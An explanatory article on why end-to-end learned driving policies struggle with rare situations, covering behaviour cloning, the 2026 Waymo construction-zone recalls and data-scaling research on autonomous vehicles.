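# Why end-to-end neural planning is hard for autonomous vehicles: rare situations and the limits of learned driving policies

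## How a neural network learns to drive

An autonomous vehicle is a car that a computer steers, accelerates and brakes for some or all of a journey. In one approach, called end-to-end driving, engineers train a neural network, or several joined together, to turn data from cameras and other sensors into a planned path, or directly into movements of the wheel and pedals. The training data comes mostly from recordings of people driving. The result is a driving policy, a rule that picks what the car does in each situation. Researchers call the car it controls the "ego vehicle" to distinguish it from other traffic.

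The older design splits the work into a chain of modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes their usual order. Cameras, radar and laser scanners (lidar) collect raw data, and a localisation step places the car on a map. Perception locates and classifies the objects around the car, marks the drivable area and estimates how fast everything is moving. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning decides what the car should do, usually as a path with speeds, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Real systems have many more parts. Stanley, the Stanford car that won a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles, ran around thirty modules in six layers, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020).

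Engineers have long used machine learning in this chain, especially for perception, but they traditionally wrote the planning rules by hand. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis that argues for the end-to-end approach, treats those hand-coded decisions as the crucial feature of modular driving.

This division makes faults easier to trace. Engineers can check each module separately, so when the car brakes for no reason, they can find out whether the perception module detected an obstacle that wasn't there or the planning module responded too strongly to a real one. However, information is lost between modules. A perception module commonly represents each moving object as a three-dimensional box, so the planner doesn't receive details that the box leaves out, such as a cyclist's glance over the shoulder. The modules are also optimised for different goals. A detector trained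 to find as many objects as possible gives a parked car far down the road the same weight as a van pulling out just ahead, though the van matters far more to the driving. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that errors in one module compound in the modules after it.

End-to-end training replaces the separate targets with a single one. The system produces a path, and a loss function measures how far it is from the desired path. Training then works backwards through every layer, adjusting each weight in the direction that would have reduced this error. This also changes the layers that process raw pixels, so they learn to detect features that improve the final path, including ones an engineer might not have thought of.

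The term "end-to-end" covers systems with very different amounts of structure between the camera image and the driving plan, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it overloaded in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. The simplest systems use a single network to turn a camera image into a steering angle, with no identifiable steps in between. The most structured use connected modules that still detect vehicles, map lanes and forecast motion, but pass learned features to one another and train together with the planner. Guan and colleagues count both as end-to-end because the final training objective in each is a driving action or plan. A failure of a bare camera-to-steering network is therefore weak evidence against a jointly trained system with visible intermediate outputs. Commercial cars make comparisons harder still because their makers often put engineered parts around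 the learned ones.

### One training example

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has released a dataset that shows what such a system learns from. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe its format. Take one moment in one recording, with the car approaching a junction. Into the network go:

- images from eight cameras, which together cover the full circle around the car;
- the car's own motion over the past four seconds, as sixteen positions a quarter of a second apart, with speeds and accelerations;
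- a route command, which is "go straight", "go left" or "go right".

The command is about as coarse as a satnav instruction. It leaves changing lanes, passing a parked van and choosing a speed to the network.

The network outputs waypoints, which are points that the car should reach at set times. At four waypoints per second, a five-second path consists of twenty pairs of coordinates, measured in metres along one axis pointing forwards from the car and another pointing to its left. In a working vehicle, a controller then turns the waypoints into steering and braking.

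Training compares the predicted waypoints with the path the car actually took over the next five seconds, which is recorded in the log. Suppose the car went straight on at 10 metres per second, so that the last waypoint lies 50 metres ahead. A network that predicts the same line at 9 metres per second is a quarter of a metre short at the first waypoint, half a metre short at the second and five metres short at the last. The average gap is about 2.6 metres. The training procedure adjusts the weights to shrink this gap, moves on to the next example, and goes through the whole dataset many times. The average is a crude measure, because a path at the right speed but 2.6 metres too far to the left has the same average gap, even though on many American roads it would put the car partly in the oncoming lane.

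Xu and colleagues drew on both manual and autonomous driving for this dataset, so some of the paths the network learns to imitate came from Waymo's own software rather than a human driver.

### The behaviour-cloning objective

Copying recorded driving in this way is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, wrote the objective with a route command in it:

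$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(F(o_i, c_i; \theta),\; a_i\big)$$

The index $i$ numbers the $N$ recorded moments. At each moment, $o_i$ is the sensor data, $c_i$ is the route command, and $a_i$ is what the expert driver did. For Codevilla and colleagues, $a_i$ was a steering angle and an acceleration; in the Waymo example, it would be the twenty waypoints. The network $F$, with weights $\theta$, proposes the action $F(o_i, c_i; \theta)$. The loss $\ell$ turns the difference between the proposed and recorded actions into one number. Codevilla and colleagues added the squared error in steering to a constant times the squared error in acceleration, where the constant sets how much acceleration counts. The notation $\min_{\theta}$ means finding the weights that make the total loss as small as possible.

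The formula includes the command because drivers can take different actions from the same view. At a crossroads, some drivers in the training data turned left and others turned right, though the camera images were nearly identical, and no function of the image alone can match both. Adding the command as an input removes most of this ambiguity and lets a passenger or a navigation program direct the car. Codevilla and colleagues tested this in simulation and on a one-fifth-scale robotic truck in a residential area.

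A second difficulty is that the formula sums only over situations that the expert got into. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), whose title refers to a widely used driving simulator, states that low error on recordings outside the training set measures performance in the expert's situations and does not by itself establish that the network can drive. The network's own small mistakes can carry the car into situations the expert never encountered, where the mistakes can grow.

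### Open loop, closed loop and the long tail

Researchers test driving policies in two ways. An open-loop test scores a plan against a recording, and the plan has no effect on what happens next. This is like pausing a dashcam film before a bend and asking a learner driver where they would steer. However bad the answer, the car in the film still takes the bend properly. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions determine what it sees next. If the same learner drives in an empty car park and turns too late, they end up facing a kerb and have to steer away from it.

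Open-loop tests are cheap and easy to repeat. Closed-loop tests need a real car or a simulator, and simulated streets differ from real ones in ways that may affect the results. Guan and colleagues want researchers to compare results only within the same kind of test.

The long tail is the collection of situations that are each rare but together too common to ignore. Someone who drives the same road to work for years will nearly always meet the same traffic, but one morning there might be a mattress in the lane, and months later a police officer might be waving cars through a red light. Neither event is likely to recur, but other equally odd ones will happen. The situations that Xu and colleagues collected occur in less than 0.03% of daily driving.

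### From ALVINN to UniAD

In 1988, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a network with a single hidden layer of 29 units that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network learned from 1,200 artificial images of roads, with no human driver involved, and followed a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second, which is slower than walking. A conventional image-processing program had driven the same course twice as fast, but had taken many months to develop and tune. Training the network took half an hour once Pomerleau had a program to generate the artificial roads. The network received no route command, and at a fork it could swing back and forth between the two branches.

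Pomerleau introduced training on human driving in a later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. After about five minutes of training on a person's steering, the network could drive the van at up to 20 miles per hour. But a driver who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there, so Pomerleau shifted each camera image sideways in software to make fourteen extra views and corrected the steering direction for each.

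The chip maker NVIDIA revived the idea with far more data and computing power. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) collected about 72 hours of driving and trained a network of about 250,000 weights to minimise the squared error between its steering and the driver's. Nobody labelled any road edges, yet the early layers came to respond to the outline of the road. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered for about 98% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates its ability, because it covers only steering and excludes lane changes and turns from one road into another, which the network had not learned. In simulation, the team counted each human takeover as six seconds of human driving. At that rate, 98% means about twelve takeovers an hour.

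By 2023 researchers' aim had shifted from steering to planning. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented UniAD, a system of connected modules. Some track road users and map the lanes, others forecast how each road user will move and which patches of ground will be occupied, and a final planner outputs waypoints. The modules communicate through "queries", learned lists of numbers that each represent something like a vehicle or a stretch of lane and can hold more information about it than a bounding box. Hu and colleagues trained the perception modules first and then the whole system together. UniAD still uses some hand-written engineering after the planner has produced its path, when an optimisation step uses a cost formula that the team wrote to push the path away from ground predicted to be occupied.

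UniAD won the best-paper award at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. Its evaluation was open-loop only, as *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out, so the results don't show how the system would handle its own errors. Researchers have since moved towards generative designs, which *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) traces to advances in language models and in diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators.

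### End-to-end driving on public roads in 2026

Tesla uses this approach in privately owned cars. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network that takes camera input and outputs vehicle controls. Versions 13 and 14 followed. In the supervised product, the driver picks a destination and the car steers, brakes and chooses lanes, while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Nebot and Berrio Perez also report that Rivian and a partnership between Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA are preparing supervised systems of this type.

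Wayve, a British company that has worked on end-to-end driving since its founding in 2017, began carrying Uber passengers in London in September 2026. It describes its technology as "based on end-to-end AI" (Wayve, 2026). Drivers remain on board, although headlines called these the UK's first autonomous rides (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*). The service is limited to 15 vehicles for one year, each with a licensed driver behind the wheel and ready to intervene (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). Waymo's taxis, by contrast, run without drivers, on software that mixes learned and engineered parts.

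Outsiders know much less about these products than about UniAD. Guan and colleagues excluded proprietary systems from their survey when too few technical details were available for comparison. Claims that a commercial car runs on "one network" depend largely on what its maker discloses.

End-to-end learning appeals to developers partly because they have fewer interfaces to write. Bojarski and colleagues wanted to avoid deciding in advance which features of a road matter and then writing "if, then, else" rules based on them. Nebot and Berrio Perez make the same point about rare situations, for which engineers can spend years adding rules without covering every case.

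Plain behaviour cloning also reduces labelling work. It needs only the recording, because the path the car took is the label, whereas a conventional perception module learns from images in which people or other software have marked the vehicles and lanes. Designs like UniAD save less of this work because their tracking and mapping modules still train on marked objects and lanes.

The argument for learned planners that seems to matter most to companies is about improvement. Engineers improve a rule-based planner by rewriting it, while a learned one can improve as the fleet sends in more driving data, including the moments when a human took over. Tesla has built much of its strategy on this. However, Guan and colleagues warn that when a jointly trained model fails, it can be hard to establish which part was responsible. Nebot and Berrio Perez are more optimistic than most about what fleet data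 can achieve. They write that models trained on millions of hours of fleet driving respond appropriately to emergency vehicles, odd pedestrian behaviour and construction zones, although nobody programmed those responses. Construction zones are the clearest test of this claim, because the road itself no longer matches the pattern the network has learned.

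## Construction zones: what the car must work out, and what went wrong in 2026

Suppose a road crew closes the right-hand lane of an American freeway for a night of resurfacing. Warning signs stand on the shoulder, the first perhaps a mile before the work. A trailer with a flashing arrow comes next, followed by a row of cones that slants across the lane to the line separating it from the adjacent lane. The cones then follow that line, with workers and machines behind them. An autonomous vehicle that arrives in the right-hand lane at 65 miles per hour has to do several different things in quick succession. Most people do them without much thought, but ordinary freeway driving offers little practice at most of them.

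### One closed lane, step by step

The car first has to notice that something has changed. Construction signs are the earliest evidence, appearing well before anything blocks the road. Behaviour cloning on ordinary driving does little to teach a policy to use them. Most freeway signs give exits, distances or places to eat, which don't affect the path of a driver staying on the road, so a network that ignored all signs would have almost the same training loss. It would tend to hold its speed until the cones were close enough to look like obstacles. At 65 miles per hour (29 metres per second), a five-second path is only about 145 metres long.

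Then the car has to treat the cones as a boundary. One cone on the shoulder means very little, but a row of forty marks a line the car must not cross, even though the gaps between cones are wide. The *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the US federal standard for road signs and cones, sets a minimum length for the taper, the slanted part of the row. At freeway speeds, that minimum in feet is the lane width in feet multiplied by the speed in miles per hour. A 12-foot lane at 65 miles per hour needs a taper of 780 feet (about 240 metres). Cones in the taper can stand up to 65 feet apart, and those along the straight part up to 130 feet (about 40 metres).

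These distances affect what a policy is likely to get wrong. In the taper, each cone stands about 30 centimetres further into the lane than the one before, so a car that stayed in its lane would hit several of them. A policy that had learned only to avoid objects would still move over, and would seem to have understood the closure. Along the straight part, however, the gaps are about eight car lengths long, and the tarmac behind them may be empty for some distance. The same policy could steer through a gap into the closed lane, especially when traffic in the open lane slows down.

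The car must also follow the cones when they conflict with the painted lines or the map. The old lines still run straight ahead under the cones, and a map made last month shows every lane open. Following the lines is correct in nearly all recorded driving, so imitation learning teaches this habit more thoroughly than almost any other. Sometimes a crew paints temporary lines without fully removing the old ones, and the car has to choose between two sets. An up-to-date map helps, and a company that knows the roadworks schedule can mark a lane as closed in advance, but crews start late, finish early or place the cones slightly differently from the plan.

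Once the car has registered that its lane is ending, it has to find a gap in the next lane and choose a suitable speed. Ordinary driving data covers merging fairly well, because drivers merge at every on-ramp, but it is less help with speed. A policy that copies freeway traffic would tend to keep up with the flow and merge late, when it should be slowing down for people working a few metres away. The car may also have to weigh hazards against each other. If a lorry is closing from behind and a van is alongside, moving into the coned-off lane can look safest because it takes the car away from both. A policy trained on normal driving has had almost no practice at judging what might be behind the cones, though it has had plenty at keeping clear of traffic.

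People at the site can overrule everything else. A worker holding a stop sign on a pole overrules a green light, and a police officer can wave cars across a solid line. Police also run "traffic breaks", in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them. A policy trained on ordinary roads learns from thousands of examples of slow vehicles with space beside them, which human drivers usually overtook, so it would tend to overtake the patrol cars too.

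Finally, the car has to recognise when it can't work out what to do. It might then slow down, pull over or ask a person for help, but none of these is safe everywhere. A car that stops in a live freeway lane, for example, is itself a hazard. A plain behaviour-cloning network has no way to signal that its output is unreliable, and it produces its twenty waypoints for a baffling scene just as it does for an empty road. Its training data also contains almost no examples of a car getting back out of a closure.

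Researchers have measured some of these abilities separately. In *ROADWork*, Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues (2024) assembled a dataset of American work zones and found that general-purpose vision models were bad at detecting the objects in them. Training a detector on the new images raised its average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 100, by about 32 points, which suggests that part of the difficulty was a lack of examples. They also used work-zone videos to train models to predict where a car should go, and the best model pointed to within half a degree of the correct goal in about 54% of cases. Many of the other predictions may still have been usable, because an error of half a degree puts a car less than a metre off to the side after 100 metres. But these were open-loop measurements, so no model had to merge, slow down or deal with a lorry.

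### Thirteen entries in the spring

Waymo's robotaxis got several of these things wrong on freeways in 2026. The company described the spring incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Manufacturers use this form to report defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

The first events happened in Phoenix, where Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, in one event on 11 April and five more on 19 April. Road authorities had planned these closures in advance, so in principle Waymo could have known about them before any car got there. On 20 April, an internal safety committee began reviewing the events. It restricted freeway driving until the company had put measures in place, including better awareness of closures.

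On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes under construction by driving between the cones that closed off the adjacent lane. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, who said it "started freaking out" near a merge. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported no collisions or injuries from any of the thirteen events. The number of entries may be higher, because Waymo wrote that its committee had considered "these and other events" when it restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

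Waymo attributed the events to the software failing to recognise the construction zone and/or "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The first cause fits the Phoenix events, since Waymo wrote that the cars did not recognise the ramp signs. For the Bay Area, it listed both causes but did not name the other hazards or say how many of the seven cars each cause applied to. The second cause plausibly means that the software detected the cones but gave more weight to something else, such as a vehicle moving in from the side. If so, better detection alone would not have fixed the problem.

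The recall covered all 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it could install new software without anyone taking a car to a garage. In the first version of the report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo described the remedy only as improving performance in and around freeway construction zones. According to an amendment on 2 July, the new software was better at recognising construction zones and gave them more appropriate priority over other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be inside one, and responded better to emergency vehicles there.

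That last item may have resulted from an incident in May. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a robotaxi that sped through a construction zone with a San Francisco couple on board and police chasing it.

Waymo changed its operations as well as its software. It took steps to identify planned closures before cars reached them, and it gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. Together, the software and operational changes addressed almost every stage of getting past a closed lane. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

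### Eleven more in the autumn

The problem came back. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the documents for a later recall, 26E086, list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, this time to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (quoted in Wilkins). On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes that a crew had closed with cones.

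Accounts of a three-car incident near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, differ on the date. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) says the cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, the day before the update. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places the incident in the previous week, which fits 9 November better. There may have been two groups of three cars, or one of the dates may be wrong. The Burlingame incident is evidence about the latest software only if it happened after the update, but Rivers and Wilkins both report from the recall documents that three cars entered closed lanes after that date.

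A different kind of failure occurred on 6 November, when a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

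The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, then banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The ban took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November. It covered Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In a statement to KQED, DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". He cited repeated entries into active zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", which he said had continued despite the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the May incidents.

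The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo demonstrates that it has fixed the problem. Potter reports that the department wants proof that the cars respond reliably to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, and has set no timetable. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order doesn't apply. Its taxis still use ordinary streets, and it continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. A company spokesperson called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

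On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086 over closed lanes and a separate recall over obeying hand signals at junctions. The closed-lane recall covered 4,488 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries and was still working on a remedy. Rivers points out that the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

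### Fixing one kind of situation at a time

Waymo had now made three rounds of changes: after the Phoenix entries, after the Bay Area entries and on 6 November. Cars had entered closed lanes again after each one, probably partly because construction zones vary so much. In Phoenix, the cars missed signs at the ramps of planned closures. In the Bay Area, they were already on the freeway and had to prioritize between the cones beside them and other hazards. Better information about planned closures would help with the Phoenix cases, but it would do little for a car that has the right map and still drives between two cones.

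Waymo has dealt with other weaknesses in the same piecemeal way. One earlier recall covered 1,212 vehicles whose software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo had updated all of them by 26 December 2024. Further recalls concerned stopped school buses (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025) and flooded roads (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The June recall was the company's sixth, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

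This approach probably suits gates better than lane closures. A better detector can pick out a gate because it is a physical object in the car's path. A lane closure is a temporary rule that often leaves the road physically open, and the crew marks it with whatever signs and cones it has brought. Engineers can fix the car's handling of every layout that has caused trouble so far and still know little about the next one.

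The fixes may still have helped. Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the reported incidents begin on 1 October, about fourteen weeks later. The June software may have worked until roadworks or routes changed, or the gap may only reflect the period Waymo chose to review for the recall.

Comparing the totals doesn't help much either. There were thirteen entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and eleven in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, but Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and its cars may have covered a very different distance in the autumn. Nobody can calculate a failure rate without a count of the closures that the cars handled correctly.

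Fifteen of the twenty-four entries happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the mistake usually affects one car. But Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one mishandles a layout, the next may well do the same, until somebody notices and diverts the rest. The software therefore probably failed on well under twenty-four distinct layouts. A road crew could still see several robotaxis arrive in one night, but Waymo can also correct the whole fleet quickly, as it did in two weeks in June.

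None of the reported entries caused a crash, and they are compatible with Waymo's safety figures. According to Potter, Waymo cites 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, over the miles its cars have driven with no one at the wheel. These are averages over all kinds of driving, and closed freeway lanes are a tiny part of it. A car could be much safer than a person on average and still be unacceptable where people are standing on the road. The DMV acted on that risk without waiting for a collision.

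These incidents are not a direct test of end-to-end driving, because Waymo's system combines learned and engineered parts. Someone who favours end-to-end learning might argue that splitting the driving task into pieces leads to faults like a badly set priority between hazards. A defender of engineered systems could reply that Waymo identified the fault and changed it within weeks, which might be harder in a single large network. The recall report is not enough to decide between them, because Waymo does not disclose in it whether the faulty priority was learned or written by hand. The incidents are good evidence that the task is difficult, even for a well-funded company with maps, remote staff and advance notice of many closures.

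Tesla's cars come closer to pure end-to-end driving, but their record in construction zones is hard to compare with Waymo's because a human driver supervises them. If a Tesla heads for a gap between cones, the driver is supposed to take over, so what might have been an entry into a construction zone becomes a takeover instead. A Tesla that entered and left a closed lane without hitting anything would not appear in crash statistics, and neither would Waymo's twenty-four entries. This makes it hard for outsiders to check Nebot and Berrio Perez's claim that models trained on fleet data handle construction zones well. Checking it would require a count of the closures that Tesla's cars met and of how many they passed without the driver stepping in.

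## How rarity limits learning from data

An obvious response to failures like Waymo's is to record more driving and train on it, since cars that drive far enough will pass plenty of closed lanes. How much this helps depends on how well a model learns from a few unusual examples among a vast number of ordinary ones. Developers also need to check whether the car has become safer after training, which is hard when the harm is rare too.

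### Three hundred clips in a million

Behaviour cloning adjusts a network to reduce its average error over all the recorded examples. Suppose a company has a million clips, and 300 of them, or 0.03%, show long-tail situations. Xu and colleagues gave that percentage as the upper limit for such situations in Waymo's dataset. If the network's error starts out the same on every clip, a change to the weights that doubles the error on those 300 alone raises the average error by 0.03%. For planned paths that are off by 87 centimetres on average, that is an increase of about a quarter of a millimetre.

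The errors on rare clips are probably larger than average. If they were five times the average, doubling them would raise the mean by 0.15%. A squared loss, like the one Codevilla and colleagues used, also gives large mistakes more weight. But rare clips would still have little effect on the total loss. In the five-times case, a change that doubled the errors on every rare clip would still lower the total loss if it reduced the errors on ordinary clips by 0.2%.

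Even everyday manoeuvres appear unevenly in recorded driving data. In the NVIDIA dataset behind *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, keeping to a lane accounts for 91.8% of the data, turns for 5.2% and lane changes for 3%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted about 20 million scenarios from nuPlan, a public planning dataset, and found that simple ones dominate there too (*Large Language Model Enhanced Differentiable Trajectory Planning for IoT-Enabled Autonomous Driving*).

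The 300 clips also vary in kind. If they cover a hundred kinds, the network gets three examples of each, and a clip of a mattress in the lane is little help with a police officer waving cars through a red light. But some kinds overlap. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, sorted driving data from the Chinese car maker Li Auto into 23 types of scenario and removed two from the training set, one of which was steering around an obstacle at highway speed. With 50,000 training demonstrations, the network did worse on the missing types than on similar ones. With two million, the gap had mostly closed, and the network did better on the highway obstacles than on some types it had trained on.

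Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the network's ability to combine fast driving and slow obstacle avoidance, which it had learned separately. That is encouraging for situations built from familiar parts, but less so for a police traffic break, where the familiar response is wrong.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rarity also makes the learning signal noisy. Training relies on the gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and amount to change each weight to reduce the loss. Computing it over the whole dataset at every step would take too long, so the software draws a small batch of examples and averages their gradients. With 512 examples per batch and long-tail clips making up 0.03% of the data, only about one batch in seven contains such a clip, which counts for 1/512 of the average. An event that appears in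 one clip in a million turns up in about one batch in two thousand.

Liu and Feng compare two ways of estimating the gradient from the same $n$ examples:

$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i, \qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\,\mathbb{I}_B(X_i)$$

Here $Y_i$ is the gradient from example $X_i$, and $\mathbb{I}_B(X_i)$ is 1 if the example belongs to the set $B$ of safety-critical events and 0 if it doesn't. The first estimate is the usual one. The second ignores ordinary examples. Liu and Feng assume that the gradients from ordinary examples average out to zero, so both estimates are correct on average. But individual ordinary gradients still scatter around zero, and all of that scatter goes into the first estimate. If gradients are also about as large for ordinary examples as for critical ones, then for each weight

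$$\operatorname{Var}(\tilde{\mu}) \ge 10^{r}\,\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu}), \qquad r = -\log_{10} P(B)$$

where $P(B)$ is the proportion of critical events. At 0.03%, the usual estimate has at least 3,300 times the variance of the other. At one in a million, the factor is a million.

Liu and Feng define rarity as a logarithm, so the exponential growth in variance they describe is less severe than it sounds. An event ten times as rare contributes a tenth as much to the average gradient, while the scatter from ordinary driving stays about the same. Under the same assumptions, learning from it takes about a hundred times as many examples with the usual estimate, and ten times as many if the software leaves out examples of ordinary driving.

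The two assumptions are hard to satisfy at the same time for a driving policy. Ordinary clips teach a new network to follow a lane, so their gradients average out to roughly zero only late in training. Liu and Feng note that equal gradient sizes are most plausible at the start, when the weights are random. Later, the rare examples probably produce larger gradients because the network handles them badly, and the true factor would then be smaller than the theorem gives. Liu and Feng write that the argument doesn't strictly need either assumption. They have applied it in most detail to a model that steers the surrounding traffic to provoke failures in a test car, rather than to a driving policy. The theorem supports the claim that rare events need special treatment more strongly than it supports any particular number.

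Leaving out ordinary examples also requires someone to decide which examples are ordinary. In an earlier preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone aren't enough. The network also needs near misses to learn how to avoid a crash, and much of a crash recording may be uneventful until another driver does something dangerous. As the car becomes safer, it gets into fewer critical situations and so provides fewer examples.

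Liu and Feng propose three remedies and think they would work best together. First, developers can find or generate more rare events and train on those. Second, they can build models that generalise and reason better, as people do when they learn to drive in under a hundred hours. Liu and Feng see language models as a promising route to this. Third, developers can make critical situations less frequent, for example with formal safety rules or roadside sensors that detect traffic around corners. Liu and Feng warn that information from these sensors can arrive late and make decisions worse.

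### What a larger training set buys

Researchers describe the benefit of more data with a scaling law, a curve fitted to the errors of models trained on different amounts. For *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues trained a simple camera-to-path network on ten datasets ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours, and tested it in places that were absent from the training data. They measured the error at the end of a three-second path, scaled so that the largest value was 1, and fitted

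$$E(h) = 0.543 + 1.358\,h^{-0.396}$$

where $h$ is the number of hours. The second term shrinks by about a quarter each time the data doubles, but the first never shrinks. At 8,192 hours the curve gives 0.581, so even unlimited data would reduce the error by less than 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimated that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement 29,000 and a 5% improvement 273,000. These estimates may be optimistic. A curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for an accuracy that actually took 8,192.

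The floor of 0.543 is specific to that network. When Naumann and colleagues used a larger image encoder, they matched the old network's best accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data. Zheng and colleagues used a more elaborate design and up to four million demonstrations, or over 30,000 hours, and fitted a curve with no floor, in which error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188. On that curve, doubling the data cuts the error by 12%, and halving the error takes about forty times as much data.

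*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes an NVIDIA driving model that reasons in words, reports an even smaller gain from more data. Going from 500,000 to two million video segments reduced the path error from 0.880 to 0.874 metres. The test used a small version of the model and trained it for the same number of steps on every dataset, so it may not have trained for long enough to benefit from the extra data.

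Another possible cause is that the recorded path gives the network too little to learn from. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) point out that a large model takes in whole images but is corrected on only a few waypoints. They also trained their model to predict future images, so that it was corrected on every part of the image. On a company dataset of 70 million frames, this extra task increased the benefit of adding data. Video prediction may also help a model learn more from a fixed set of recordings. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), repeated passes over the same 5,500 hours worked as well as fresh data for a model that generates driving video, although that model didn't have to drive.

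### From recordings to closed-loop driving

The results so far are mostly open-loop. In closed-loop tests, several research groups found that the gains stopped early. Naumann and colleagues tested their models on two simulated highway routes with very little traffic and measured how far each drove before leaving the road. The distance grew with the training set up to 256 hours of data, then levelled off at around one kilometre. Neither a larger planning component nor training images altered to look more like the simulator made any difference.

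Zheng and colleagues saw a more mixed pattern in a hundred reconstructed scenes. Navigation and efficiency scores kept rising with more data, but safety and comfort scores improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a behaviour-cloning policy the positions of nearby vehicles instead of camera images. Its closed-loop results still approached a plateau after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, which poor image perception can't explain.

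Waymo's researchers got a different answer in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, about 55 times NVIDIA's largest set. They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million weights to find the best model size and number of examples for a given amount of computing. The ideal model size grew with computing to the power 0.63 and the ideal number of examples to the power 0.44, so ten times the computing calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. The best models were about one-fiftieth the size of language models trained with the same computing, which suggests that driving needs a lot of data relative to model size. The researchers suspect that uncommon kinds of driving are part of the reason.

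In simulation, the number of failed scenarios also fell as computing increased. Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale of their models, and they think earlier studies missed this link because they compared models that differed in many ways at once. That is a reasonable point about comparisons between rival designs, but Naumann and colleagues also kept the design fixed and still found a plateau. Other differences may matter more. The Waymo models received tracked road users, road lines and traffic-light states instead of raw sensor data, so they were not end-to-end systems. At every step, the policy also generated 128 possible plans and chose one close to the others, with a preference for making progress, which would tend to discard unusual plans. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so some of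 the improvement could come from driving at a more human pace.

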